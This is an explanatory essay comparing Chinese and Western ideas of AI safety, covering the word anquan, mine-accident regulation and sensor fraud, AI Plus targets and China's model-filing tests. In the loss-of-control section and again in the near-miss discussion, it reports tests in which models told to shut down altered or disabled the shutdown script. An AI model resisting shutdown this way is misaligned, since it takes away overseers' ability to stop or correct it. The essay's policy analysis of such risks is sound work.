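# Chinese and Western priorities in AI safety: work safety, industrial development and frontier-model risk

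## What "safety" means in Chinese and Western AI policy

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. The governments of China, the United States and the European countries all say they want it, and in 2023 most of the larger ones signed a joint declaration supporting it, but they do not always have the same harms in mind. Chinese AI policy grew out of the state's older efforts to prevent accidents in mines and factories, build up industry, and keep political control over what people read and publish. The international summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 grew instead out of concern that the most capable AI models could cause a catastrophe.

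### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese policies use the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers mostly use "safety" when they fear accidents and "security" when they fear attackers or spies. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the Chinese word does not separate the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests to an international reader from a much wider set of concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to politically sensitive content. Some analysts write "safety/security" when the context does not show which is meant.

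The apparent meaning of a Chinese AI policy can depend on its translator. In July 2024 the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party held their Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. The official English version of its decision, by translators at the Party's Institute of Party History and Literature, promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal version, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds more like a regulator with powers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) notes that the English versions of some earlier documents used "security" where this one uses "safety". The Chinese word each time was *anquan*, which covers both meanings. Someone who compared only the English texts could wrongly conclude that the Party's concern had shifted from hackers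 and spies to runaway AI. The new English may be a deliberate signal to foreign readers, but it is weak evidence of a new policy.

The surrounding text is better evidence of what the leaders meant. The same paragraph of the plenum decision lists "workplace safety", "food and drug safety", "biosafety and biosecurity" and "cybersecurity" under the heading of public security. Each of these terms contains the word *anquan* in Chinese, and "biosafety and biosecurity" translates a single Chinese term. From these neighboring terms, Sheehan infers that the leaders meant large threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. They dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section.

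Other translations are just as loose. In September 2024 a Chinese standards body, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), issued a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. Its English title, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), uses "safety", but within days the state newspaper China Daily (2024) was describing it as a framework on "artificial intelligence security". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a white paper from a leading Chinese think tank uses "security" throughout its opening, although the passage is about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the worries of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which most English speakers would call safety. The Chinese news site dbw.cn (2018) reported in English that President Xi Jinping wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", but "safe" was probably misleading. Sheehan judges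 from the context that Chinese leaders who used this phrase were thinking of national security and of China's sovereign control over the technology.

English-speaking governments choose deliberately between "safety" and "security". Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The name of its American counterpart now includes neither word.

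### Four things that "AI safety" can name

Safe workplaces and machines are the oldest concern. The Chinese state's system for preventing, reporting and punishing accidents in production, from mines to chemical plants, is called *anquan shengchan* (安全生产), or work safety. AI adds a new source of accidents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the current edition of the official catalogue, covers robots and other machines that act in the physical world. A machine in a factory, an operating theatre or a vehicle may injure someone or disrupt production if it acts on a "hallucination" (a false output made up by the model), misreads its sensors or has a hardware fault. Western countries have many laws on dangerous machinery, but people there seldom have it in mind when they speak of AI safety.

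The same Chinese word also covers permitted content and political order. Before a company may offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must complete model filing, a process of registration and testing with the internet regulator. China Media Project, a media research group, examined the testing standards that took effect in November 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 risks. Some of the 31 would be familiar to any Western developer, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability". One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, tests whether a model treats the advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The aim is political security, meaning the protection of Party rule and social order, and a model can fail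 such a test with an accurate answer.

Chinese and Western uses of "safety" are closest on data and network security. Engineers in both places worry that attackers will poison training data, steal a model's weights (the numbers it has learned in training) or slip hidden instructions into its input. But TC260's drafters go further than a Western security engineer would. They list foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips and software among the safety risks of computing infrastructure, whereas the US government defends its chip controls as a security measure.

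When many Western researchers use the phrase "AI safety" without further explanation, they mean catastrophic risk from frontier models. Those who hold the frontier-risk view think this risk should be the top priority of policy. The Chinese catalogue also covers it. TC260 writes that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, asks whether its development will outrun human foresight and control, and calls for work on agreed rules for catastrophic risks.

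One Chinese document therefore covers all four under a single Chinese word. An official in Beijing and an official in London can both endorse "AI safety" in good faith while ranking these harms quite differently. Each government's compulsory rules help show how it ranks them. In China, a public chatbot must pass content tests before it launches, but the catalogue that includes catastrophic risk is non-binding guidance.

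The categories also overlap. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a chemical plant's control system and caused an explosion, the event would be both a network attack and a production accident. If enough people died, it would also be a catastrophe.

### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the attending governments similarly defined it as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", together with some narrower systems that could do similar harm. The models that qualify change as the technology improves. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when the delegates met, but it is now far behind the frontier.

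Lawmakers need a firmer definition, and California's legislature wrote one into SB 53, a state law of September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a frontier model as a broadly trained general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Because a fixed number soon becomes outdated, the legislators also required a state agency to review the definition every year.

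Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic damage. The usual example is a small group that gets expert help from a model in making and releasing a dangerous virus. SB 53 puts the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. A frontier model must also have contributed materially in one of three ways:

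- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The Californian definition covers only disasters that involve a frontier model. It would exclude a failure of simple control software that killed 200 workers at a chemical plant, which a Chinese work-safety inspector would consider a central case.

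Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. TC260's drafters give a small example from industry reports, in which some models told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working on their task. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and it would be far more serious if the model were running a power grid.

"Control" also has two meanings in Chinese policy. In October 2023, Xi called for AI to always remain "under human control", wording that matched what Western safety researchers ask for. Sheehan reads the older phrase "reliable and controllable" as referring to whether China controlled the technology or depended on foreigners for it.

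### Who decides

In China:

- The Party centre, meaning Xi and the Politburo, sets the direction. Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, the first since 2018 according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), and used it to call for superiority in AI as well as for new laws and risk monitoring.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs model filing and guided the drafting of the risk catalogue.
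- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes AI in industry. Its think tank, as Concordia AI found, wrote about frontier risks in several reports in 2024.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, coordinates AI Plus, the programme of August 2025 for spreading AI through industry, government and daily life.
- The Ministry of Emergency Management oversees work safety and disaster response. Its data centre helped to draft TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a proposed guide to the safe use of AI.
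- The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, deals with espionage and foreign threats.

In the West:

- The White House sets American federal policy. In October 2026 President Donald Trump gave the subject to a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as reported by Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.
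- The Commerce Department houses the federal testing centre, CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). Its staff now also report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).
- American states pass laws of their own, such as SB 53. The federal government has been trying to clear such laws away since an executive order of December 2025.
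- The European Commission enforces the European Union's AI Act on the makers of general-purpose models.
- The UK government runs the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and studies their risks.
- The companies decide what to build and when to release it. The largest publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them.

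Governments and companies from both sides have met at four summits:

- Bletchley Park, United Kingdom: November 2023
- Seoul, South Korea: May 2024
- Paris, France: February 2025
- New Delhi, India: February 2026

### Divisions within China and within the West

"China" and "the West" are shorthand, and opinion is divided within each. Sheehan reports that several parts of the Chinese state compete for leadership on AI governance, and that the country's scientists disagree about how urgent the extreme risks are. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, described human-level general AI as a distant possibility. Three years earlier, Gao had co-written a paper warning that such a system would by default end in catastrophe. At the same conference Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, argued for an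 urgent shift of research effort towards safety. Yao has a following in policy circles, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists him among the leading figures of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, along with the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the government adviser Xue Lan.

Some Western critics regard catastrophic risk as a distraction from harms that AI already does, such as biased advice on criminal sentences. The American government's official AI site, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, puts the country "in a race to achieve global dominance", an aim closer to Beijing's drive for technological strength than to the Bletchley declaration. But the government is split. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes Cabinet factions so divided that the new task force will have to reconcile them. When the White House presented an executive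 order and an accord with industry in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance favoured working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, asked for a law requiring government testing of the most advanced models before release.

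## The Chinese official case: AI safety as accident prevention

Accident prevention is the easiest part of the Chinese position to quantify. In 2025 more than 19,800 workplace accidents killed over 18,000 people in China, about 50 a day, according to official figures in China Daily's *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025* (2026). Accidents fell 8.7 percent from the year before, and deaths fell 7 percent. Natural disasters, by comparison, left 763 people dead or missing. The nine accidents the Ministry of Emergency Management classed as major killed 129 people, so nearly all the victims died in smaller ones.

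Large accidents, though, bring in the national leadership. On 28 September 2026, after several such accidents, Premier Li Qiang held a national video conference on work safety. *Chinese premier urges solid workplace safety measures to prevent major accidents* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, lists his concerns as fires, illegal subcontracting, fireworks, ships, hazardous chemicals, construction sites and holiday traffic. Li told companies to replace outdated equipment, and officials to improve early warning and the inspection of hazards. AI, a recent addition to a system that officials built for fires, explosions and collapses, does not appear in the article.

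### Who is responsible

Work safety begins with the company, whose managers must install the equipment that regulations require and look for and remove hazards themselves. The rules for coal mining are very detailed. A mine must have methane sensors at the coal face, in tunnels under construction and in the airways that carry used air out. Every miner must carry a locator card, a radio tag that shows the control room where its wearer is. The head of a mine must go underground with a shift at least five times a month, as China Youth Daily explained in June 2026.

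Local governments supervise the companies on their territory. Guizhou province, for example, assigns safety inspectors to individual coal mines. Under the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, the master plan for disasters of every kind, the local Party secretary and the head of the local government are also personally accountable for how they handle an emergency.

Ministries also have duties under the "three musts" rule, which requires whoever manages an industry, a line of business or a production operation to manage its safety as well. The Ministry of Emergency Management coordinates the work, and the National Mine Safety Administration has its own bureaus and inspectors in the provinces. With so many bodies, it can be hard to say which should have noticed a problem. Shanxi, a large coal province, proposed a clearer division of duties in July 2026. Under draft rules reported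 by the news site The Paper, the province's emergency department would supervise coal mine safety, while its planning and energy departments would approve new projects.

### How inspectors look for hazards

Central inspectors check the work of companies and local officials. In 2025 the office of the Work Safety Commission, under the State Council (China's cabinet), sent out 22 inspection teams.

Beijing Daily's *图纸上160米“共用回风巷”被查出，矿方辩称“画错了”* (2026) follows one such team to a Shanxi mine in June 2026. An expert asked why the ventilation drawings showed used air from one mining district passing through another on its way out, then measured the drawing with a ruler and found that the two districts shared 160 metres of airway. The mine's technician said the drawing was wrong. The expert then sent for the design records, which showed that the managers had enlarged a district without changing its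 ventilation. In a shared airway, gas or smoke from an accident in one district can quickly reach the miners in the other. The official criteria list this fault as a "major accident hazard", so the team did not have to estimate how likely an explosion was.

Sensors let officials monitor a site when no inspector is there. On the evening of 9 May 2026, officials in Guizhou saw on their remote system that methane at the Yangjiazhai mine had reached 1.75 percent, above the alarm level of 1 percent. When they investigated, they found that only one of the four sensors in the area was working properly. The state broadcaster CCTV reported in December that staff had moved the other three on the orders of the manager on duty. They had put one under a compressed-air pipe, where fresh air kept its reading close to zero. When staff noticed the fourth sensor had raised the alarm, they disconnected it.

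Two local inspectors were responsible for the mine, and a screen in its duty room showed the sensor data live. The inspectors told CCTV that they had seen nothing abnormal, although the data curves had obvious problems. An official of the mine safety bureau said the motive for the fraud was money, because accurate readings would have forced the managers to stop production and evacuate. The system detected the danger only because the staff had missed one sensor when they falsified the readings.

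### What happens to officials after an accident

Thirteen days later, on 22 May 2026, gas exploded in the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi's Qinyuan county. Of the 247 people underground, 82 died, two went missing and 128 were injured, according to Yang (2026), in *“塌方式”腐败！这个局局长、副局长、总工、处长、调研员全被查*. It was China's deadliest mine accident in over a decade.

Xinhua's reporters found fraud here as well, including two sets of drawings and two monitoring systems, according to their investigation reprinted in *山西又一干部涉82死矿难被查* (2026). Staff hid unregistered coal faces behind doors of wire mesh and sacking, sprayed to look like rock. When inspectors came, someone at the entrance warned the miners below, who shut the doors and smeared them with coal dust. The board at the entrance listed 124 people underground, about half the real number, because many had gone down without locator cards. Regulators had penalised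 the mine at least five times in five years, including a fine in 2025 for a hidden coal face. In January 2026 the provincial authorities still rated its safety as average.

The State Council itself investigates the most serious accidents. Within five days of the gas explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi, it had formed a team under the minister of emergency management, with members from the police, the trade unions, the energy and mining regulators and the provincial government. According to Beijing News's *国务院成立山西留神峪煤矿“5·22”特别重大瓦斯爆炸事故调查组* (2026), the team was to establish the responsibility of the local government and the industry's regulators as well as that of the company. Officials from the Party's anti-corruption body attended its first meeting. Chinese accident investigators follow a principle called the "four no let-offs", which bars them from closing a case until they have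 found the cause, dealt with the people responsible, put remedies in place and made sure those involved have learned from it.

The Party did not wait for the inquiry to finish:

- On 2 June the provincial anti-corruption authorities announced an investigation of Zhao Yongjin, the Party secretary of Qinyuan county. Zhao had inspected the mine a few months before the explosion, according to Zhang (2026), in *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account after fatal safety failures*.
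- On 7 June three of the county's emergency-management officials followed, among them the director of the bureau, as shown in Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026).
- On 10 June the authorities named a deputy head of the provincial emergency department, in Xinhua's *Emergency official under investigation after fatal north China coal mine explosion* (2026).
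- Between 22 June and 20 July they announced investigations of at least eight officials of the mine safety bureau in Shanxi, including its head. Yang notes that the announcements for five of them mention the explosion, while those for the head and two other leaders do not.

These were investigations, not convictions, but they show why accidents matter to officials' careers. An explosion in a privately controlled mine can put at risk the position of a county's Party secretary, its most powerful official. Courts can also impose prison sentences. In October 2026 a Shanxi court jailed 41 people for between one and 16 years over 48 mining accidents that killed 54 people between 2006 and 2022. Xinhua's *41 sentenced to jail for major mining accidents in north China* (2026) lists failing to report accidents and bribing officials among the crimes.

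Heavy punishment gives people a strong reason both to prevent accidents and to hide them. The national emergency plan, evidently written with this in mind, forbids local officials to suppress reports or to send late, false or incomplete ones. The 2025 figures for accidents and deaths come from the same system, so some of the reported fall may be real progress and some may be concealment. The published totals are not enough to separate the two.

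### AI as a safety tool

AI first entered this system as a new kind of safety equipment. On 10 August 2026, less than three months after Liushenyu, China's planning commission and its energy regulator published a five-year plan for the coal industry. *China to accelerate AI, robot use in high-risk coal mines* (Zhang, 2026) reports that robots are to take over hazardous posts, and mining companies are to use AI in design, production, maintenance and safety management. The planners also want pilot mines and language models specialised for the industry. They single out disaster-prone mines and mines that have had major accidents for these upgrades. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, said robots should take on jobs such as inspecting deep shafts at 50°C and detecting gas leaks.

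The timing suggests that the plan was a response to the disaster, but the published account does not describe it as one. The planners also aimed to strengthen coal's role in China's energy supply. A mine with fewer people in it can be both safer and more productive, so they did not have to choose.

Regulators went after hidden coal faces more directly in a notice that they presented on 27 November. It covers every working underground coal mine in the country, as Legal Daily reported, and mine owners must install or improve three systems:

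- **People.** Cameras must cover every entrance that a person can use. AI software counts the miners going in and out, with an accuracy of at least 95 percent, and compares the total underground with the number of locator cards. A difference of more than ten people sets off an alarm.
- **Coal.** Scales and meters record output. The alarm sounds if a mine produces more than 30 percent of its approved annual capacity in three months, or more than 110 percent in a year.
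- **Electricity.** Meters record the power that goes underground, since a hidden coal face uses electricity even if it is missing from the drawings.

An accurate camera count would have set off the alarm at Liushenyu, where the entry board was wrong by 123 people, many times the alarm threshold. The regulators also expect cheating, so they require at least two cameras at each entrance, filming each other, and software that detects when someone has moved, covered or smeared a camera. This is a sensible use of AI, because the tricks that miners described to China Youth Daily are simple. Some team leaders sent part of a shift down without cards to get round the legal limit on numbers. In a Hebei mine in 2024, eight people left their cards in a tunnel outside the work area. One miner said that managers who were supposed to be underground often had someone else carry their cards. Regulators cleared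 510 hidden coal faces in 2023, but Liushenyu shows that they did not find them all. The new cameras will not help at an entrance that the owner has kept off the drawings, although electricity and output data might.

The Ministry of Emergency Management also has a language model, called Jiu'an, which officials at all levels are using more for work-safety supervision and disaster response (Jiang, 2025, *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model*). The ministry's data centre built the model with the technology company Baidu and other partners. Version 2.0 came out in December 2025. Du, in *应急管理“久安”大模型2.0升级多项核心能力*, reports that its developers used more than 5.1 million specialist texts and that it scored above 91 percent in tests of its knowledge of six fields, including hazardous chemicals and mines. That score is evidence that the model knows these fields, but not that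 factories under its supervision have fewer accidents.

The government also wants to expand the safety equipment industry. In August 2026 the industry and emergency ministries set a target of 1.4 trillion yuan (about $206 billion) in output by 2030, up from just over 1 trillion in 2025. They want some manufacturers to become internationally competitive. Xinhua's *China to boost industry of equipment for safety, emergency response* (2026) mentions drones and satellite links in flood control but not AI. The plan is therefore better evidence that officials treat safety as a source of growth than that they rely on AI for safety.

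AI Plus is a broader programme that covers public safety among many other areas. Under it, the State Council wants more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (2025) describes an emergency system in which people and machines work together and AI helps to plan disaster prevention and rescue. It also reports that carmakers have used AI-driven maintenance to cut equipment failures in their factories by 20 percent. The article then discusses the risks of AI itself, such as decisions that nobody can explain, false output and AI-driven cyberattacks. It concludes that these are "stage-specific challenges" which better technology will resolve. Many people who hold the frontier-risk view would disagree, because they doubt that safety techniques will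 keep up with the models.

### AI as a hazard

In July 2024 the Party's leaders promised AI safety oversight in the public-security section of the Third Plenum decision, treating AI as a public danger. China Media Project observed that the decision had few specifics, but TC260 published its catalogue of AI risks within two months.

The Party also published a study guide to explain the decision to its members. The publishers belong to its propaganda and personnel departments, which makes the guide a good source for what officials were supposed to learn. An English version is available as Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. One of the questions is why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety, and the guide gives three reasons:

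- AI is developing fast and may disrupt employment, law, ethics, privacy and international relations, so the state should act in advance.
- Good economic growth requires it. Countries have often chosen "development first, governance later" and regretted it, and China should not pursue growth at the expense of safety. It should develop AI and govern it at the same time.
- China wants to take part in the global governance of AI and to lead it. The guide mentions the rules of the United States and the European Union, and Britain's summit at Bletchley.

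The argument about growth would apply equally to a coal mine and a language model, but the answer places AI safety under Xi's "overall national security" concept, which covers areas from military and political security to food and energy. The answer does not mention industrial accidents. It also warns of AI risks that are hard to foresee but does not specify them.

The National Emergency Response Plan followed in February 2025, replacing a plan from 2005. The new plan requires local governments and ministries to monitor AI safety for early signs of an emergency, along with earthquakes, infectious diseases, food and drug safety, and unusual movements in financial markets.

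The plan shows that the central leadership considers AI a possible source of sudden public emergencies and wants officials to look out for them. It divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social order, but does not name AI in any of these four classes. Accidents include cybersecurity and data incidents as well as explosions in factories and mines, so many AI failures would probably belong in that class. It is not obvious who would take charge of them, because the Ministry of Emergency Management coordinates the response to production accidents, while the internet regulator handles network and data incidents.

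Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks this way of classifying AI was an important change. In an interview with Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, he said that when the Party had previously talked about AI and *anquan*, it mostly meant ideology, political stability and content control. It treated AI regulation as a matter of managing public opinion, which it could leave to the internet regulator. The plenum decision and some of the official explanations that followed grouped AI safety with large-scale industrial safety, or used terms that had previously referred to large industrial accidents. This seemed to Sheehan closer to Western usage and to worries about catastrophic risk. In his view, China and the West had for a time been talking about "fundamentally different things", but there was now an area where their scientists, at least,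 might mean the same thing.

This reading seems right about the direction of the change. A large industrial accident is sudden, physical and unintended, which makes it closer to a loss of control over AI than a forbidden chatbot answer is. But the study guide gives the reading little support, so it depends mostly on where the plenum decision put AI and on the other explanations Sheehan had in mind. The category is also wide enough to include both a factory robot that starts a fire and a model that escapes its developers, so an official could take AI accidents seriously for years without thinking about frontier models.

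### Can accident prevention cover a catastrophe?

There is a strong case for starting with accidents. They kill more than 18,000 people a year in China, even by official figures that may be too low. If AI prevented only one in a hundred of these deaths, it would save about 180 people every year. No frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely one is. The Chinese state also has working tools against accidents. Its inspectors can enter a mine, measure the gas and compare the drawings with the tunnels, and the authorities can halt production. After a disaster, the state can punish the owner, the regulator and the county's Party secretary. As AI takes over more machines in mines, factories and vehicles, inspectors can extend these methods to it, and the annual death count gives at least a rough idea of whether they are succeeding.

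The main objection is that all these tools depend on experience. The 1 percent methane alarm and the rule on separate airways are based on what engineers learned from many gas explosions. Nobody has a comparable number for the point at which people lose control of an AI system, and an unprecedented catastrophe has no accident record from which to estimate one. Punishment also depends on learning from past accidents. The investigations after Liushenyu may make other county secretaries more careful, but if an AI system killed millions of people, or if nobody could stop it, there might be no second chance to apply the lesson.

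Chinese emergency planners can reply, in part, that their work begins before an accident happens. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, has separate chapters on prevention and preparation and on monitoring and early warning, both before the chapter on rescue. The national plan puts prevention first and calls for officials to practise "extreme-case thinking". If an event is improbable but very dangerous and outside normal experience, officials are to raise the level of response without hesitation. They must also immediately report anything that might grow into a major emergency, however minor it looks at first. Since July 2026 China has also had a national standard for building scenarios, a method that can be used for events without a record. Planners imagine an emergency, work out the tasks it would create, compare these with their capabilities and revise their plans.

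This is good evidence that the Chinese system does more than react to disasters, but it is not yet a plan for AI. In the national plan, AI safety is one item in a long list, with no explanation of what officials should monitor, what would count as a warning sign or who would raise the alarm. The scenario method would be useful here only if planners included an AI catastrophe among their scenarios. Official policy also doesn't guarantee prevention. The Liushenyu coal mine exploded even though prevention was already official policy in the industry, with sensors, locator cards and resident inspectors.

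Work safety may have more to offer in how it treats near misses. The gas at Yangjiazhai did not explode, but regulators still treated the high reading as a serious event and looked for its cause. AI developers already see somewhat similar warning signs, such as the tests in which models disabled a shutdown script. A government that treated AI as it treats methane could require developers to report every such result, without first settling how likely a catastrophe is. It would also have to expect companies to hide results. The staff at Yangjiazhai moved their sensors because an accurate reading would have stopped production, and a company in a hurry to release a model could have the same reason to hide a bad test result.

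## The Chinese official case: development first, under political control

Chinese AI companies are in a hurry partly because their government wants them to be. China's leaders see slow progress as a danger, and they also want the Party to control how AI affects public opinion. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". In the same month the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published a long essay on the dangers of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) covers both the warning and the refusal. The two are consistent if the worst danger is dependence on another country's AI.

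### Why falling behind counts as a danger

Chen called AI the "main arena of global technological competition" in David Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). He wanted the state to treat it as a strategic industry because it drives development in many other fields. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International that AI is a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing, and that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms.

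The official case also includes a historical argument. Xi Jinping opened a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, printed in People's Daily (2026), by citing the steam engine, electricity and the internet, each of which changed production and daily life. Chinese schoolbooks partly blame the country's nineteenth-century defeats by foreign powers on its missing out on the steam engine.

For China, a universal pause would also mean accepting the Americans' lead in AI and their control over the hardware. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and Washington restricts the chips that China can buy. Gao Wen, the laboratory director who once co-wrote a paper on the catastrophic risks of human-level AI, now sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," Gao told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, according to *China's AI Experts Reject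 US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao thought regulators should make AI systems trustworthy and not hold back the technology "simply because of one concern or another".

Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, compared the AI race to a marathon with a blurred finishing line. Wu thinks the country that spreads AI through its economy most efficiently will win, whoever makes the breakthroughs, as Ma (2026) reported in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*. If that is right, China could accept some slowing at the frontier as long as adoption continued. The official replies to Amodei expressed no interest in such a deal.

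### The formula of development and security

The standard official phrase is that China must "coordinate development and security" (统筹发展和安全). Chen (2026) explains in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, an essay for the Party journal Qiushi, that the Party's Central Committee made this one of the principles for the 2026-2030 Five-Year Plan. In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, the Fudan University scholar Yao describes the approach as "two hands, both strong". Legislators have written the same idea into the Cybersecurity Law through an article on AI, in force since 1 January 2026, that supports basic research and key technologies and also calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and new methods of supervision. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan reads the article as a commitment to both development and security.

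Officials give development and security equal standing but different roles. In the September essay Chen called innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". Once a company has met that minimum, more development is still welcome, but more security is optional. The formula does not specify where the baseline lies, so a security official can cite it to demand another review, and an industry official can cite it to argue that the reviews have gone far enough.

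Many officials and advisers avoid the conflict by treating security as a condition of growth. In a January 2026 report on AI safety governance, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank, wrote of putting a "safety core" inside the "development flywheel". Wu said that ordinary users will not dare to use AI until they know how safe it is, and that a power company will not dare to deploy it without knowing how much damage a mistake could do and who would be liable. Wu added that a regulator cannot supervise AI without a way to measure the risk.

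This is a good account of safety in an electricity grid or a bank. It works less well for a model that might be too dangerous to build, because the developer's safest choice would be to stop, and the formula doesn't obviously allow for that.

### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

The State Council published its AI Plus policy on 26 August 2025 and addressed it to every province and ministry. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its main targets are for the penetration rate of AI agents and "new-generation intelligent terminals" (devices with AI built in) to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). The policy also aims for China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

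It is unclear what the 70 percent figure measures. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, applies it to AI applications in the six areas, while CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025) applies it only to smart terminals. Neither source gives a denominator, which could be people, companies or devices.

More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier, according to an official survey reported in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). That is about half of the population and over 60 percent of internet users. Chen's essay gives a figure of more than 500 million users of AI products for the same month. The two figures may measure different things, and the government would have several numbers to choose from if it wanted to announce success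 in 2027.

The main promoters are the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The commission and the energy regulator issued a separate plan for energy, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission*. The manufacturing plan calls for the deep use of three to five general-purpose models and for 1,000 companies to serve as benchmarks for others (CSET, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*). In January 2026, the agency that supervises the central state-owned companies reported that these companies and their partners had created more than 1,000 uses for AI. Quanzhou Evening News' *央企“AI+”专项行动取得积极进展* (2026) mentions power dispatching, fault prediction and trials of robots in car factories.

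Local officials have their own reasons to promote AI. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that they want to build computing infrastructure and demonstrate adoption. Their superiors decide promotions partly by how well they meet targets, and a new computing centre is easy to show to a visiting superior. How much AI counts in promotion decisions is not public. But the incentive is the opposite of the one in work safety, where a county's Party secretary can lose their post over one explosion. Nobody has yet reported a local official losing a post because an AI system failed.

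In the Five-Year Plan for 2026-2030, AI is a matter of both development and security. Wu Dong, chief engineer of the internet regulator, said in November 2025 that AI development would remain a priority in the plan period, according to Li (2025), in *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*. Chen, in an essay reprinted by Caixin, treats the prevention of AI risks as part of the plan's programme for modernising the national security system.

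### How a model reaches the Chinese public

The internet regulator controls the entrance to this market through model filing. The word "filing" (备案) suggests a company that merely notifies the authorities, but in practice it works much like a licence, in roughly five steps:

1. **The developer works out whether the rules apply.** Under interim measures that the regulator and six other bodies issued in 2023, they cover generative AI services for the public in mainland China. A service must file if it can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice takes in the general chatbots. Laboratories and companies that use a model only internally are exempt. An app built on a model that someone else has already filed needs only a simpler local registration.
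2. **The developer cleans the training data.** It must filter out prohibited material and follow set methods when people label data for training.
3. **The developer tests the model's answers.** Its bank of 2,000 or more questions must cover every kind of content the service generates and every language it supports.
4. **The regulator reviews the results.** The developer applies to the provincial office, which checks the application before the national office decides.
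5. **The developer keeps testing.** It must update the question bank at least once a month, so that the tests keep up with the news and with new ways of getting round the filters.

The present standard, in force since 1 November 2025, grew out of a technical document published in February 2024 by TC260, the standards committee behind the official risk catalogue. To pass under that document, a model had to answer acceptably at least 90 percent of 1,000 questions drawn from the bank and refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a list that no model should answer. It could refuse no more than 5 percent of another list, which included ordinary questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. These pass marks suggest that the regulator wants models to discuss politics, and to do so correctly by the Party's standards, since a developer could not pass by making its model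 refuse to discuss it.

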